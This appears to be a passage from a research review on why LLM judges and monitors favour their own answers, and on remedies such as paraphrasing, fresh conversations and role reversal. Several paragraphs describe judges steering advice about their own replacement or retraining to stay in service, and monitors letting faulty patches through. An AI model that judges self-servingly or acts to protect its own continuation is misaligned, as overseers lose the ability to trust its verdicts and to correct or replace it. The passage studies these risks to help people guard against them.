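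Mahbub and Feng then disguised the answers more thoroughly by having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both would be in the judge's style. If style caused all of the bias, this should have removed it. Instead, judges became better at recognising their own answers and more likely to prefer them when those answers were wrong. Mahbub and Feng conclude that, with no difference in style left, the judges chose the answer they agreed with. Another possible explanation is that a judge paraphrases an argument less convincingly when it disagrees with the conclusion.

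Style still had some influence. In another test, Mahbub and Feng swapped the explanations, pairing the rival's correct option with the judge's explanation and the judge's wrong option with the rival's. The three stronger judges then chose the correct option more often, while the two weaker ones chose it less often.

Li and colleagues also got mixed results from rewriting. When a third model neutralised the style of the students' answers, the bias between GPT-4o's and Gemini's students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. But paraphrasing slightly increased GPT-4's bias, to 18.7 points, on the pairs that people had compared. So paraphrasing can reduce the bias that comes from style, but it can't fix a judge's errors about which answers are correct.

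That second part may be larger. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiment on long passages, two of the three judges were no more likely to choose their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. The third, Llama 4 Scout, chose its own wrong answers 35% of the time, but only 6.5 percentage points of this remained after the control. Disguising the judge's own answers would not address the cause of the other 28.5 points.

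The control can also change which judge a developer should worry about. Among the eleven judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested on programming, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own bad answers at one of the lowest rates, but it had the largest remainder after the control.

### Changing how the judge works

When an agent reviews its own actions, the best-supported remedy is to have a user present the action in a new conversation. GPT-5 graded its own patches most accurately in this condition. This is the clearest success for the authorship view, because the remedy changes neither the action nor the model. A new conversation wouldn't help with a mistake that the model repeats whenever it sees the same code.

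Warning the judge about its bias is easier but much less reliable. A reminder corrected none of the biased verdicts that Barzdukas and colleagues tested, and a similar prompt slightly increased GPT-4's bias in Li and colleagues' experiment. But telling Claude Code to grade fairly removed its preference for answers labelled with a Claude name. Perhaps a warning works when the bias comes from a visible label, which the judge can ignore, but not when it comes from the judge's sincere assessment that its own answer is better.

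Yang and colleagues had more success by having the judge compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most of these won overall. In the judges with the largest biases, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, which would take a bias of 31 points down to about 21. The method may work by making it harder for one attractive feature, such as a familiar layout, to decide the whole verdict.

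Role reversal is more useful for detecting bias than for removing it. Before acting on a model's advice about its replacement, a company could ask the model again in the roles of successor and neutral adviser. If the answers differ, people should decide. This would have sent at least 55% of gpt-oss-20b's scenarios to people, which is too much human review for routine work but reasonable for a rare and important decision. Consistent answers can still be bad, since a model that always recommends the newer system will pass the check.

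### The cost of being wrong about motive

The judging-error view has so far best predicted failures in routine grading and monitoring. It predicts that judges will favour unrelated models that make the same mistakes they do, which the authorship and stake views do not. The familiarity view explains why judges also favour models trained on their text, and the authorship view best explains what happens when an agent reviews what it has just done. Only the stake view identifies decisions about the judge's own future as a particular risk, but the evidence for it comes from invented scenarios.

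A developer who wrongly assumes a motive will spend effort on the wrong remedy. The developer might hide from a judge that its verdicts affect which model stays in service, or train it to disclaim any wish to survive, and then trust the judge more. Faulty patches that both monitors miss would still get through. Training a model to deny a motive also makes a real one harder to find, as Migliarini and colleagues note when explaining why they don't just ask models whether they want to survive. A developer who treats every lenient verdict as scheming may also discard a monitor that would have worked well in a new conversation.

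Wrongly assuming that a judge has no motive usually does little harm, because nearly all of its work has no bearing on its future, and the remedies for shared mistakes and familiar style are worth using anyway. The assumption is dangerous in the few decisions that do affect the judge's future. A developer might measure a judge's bias on thousands of summaries, find it small, and then let the judge decide when to retrain its own model. Those measurements would not warn the developer if the judge acted to protect itself in that role. Its bad advice could then help keep it in place.

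The right precautions against self-interested judging depend on the decision being made. Looking for a hidden motive behind every grade would take a lot of work and, on present evidence, would mostly be futile. Keeping a model from having the final say on its own retraining, replacement or restriction takes little work because such decisions are rare, and it protects against honest mistakes as well as self-interested ones.
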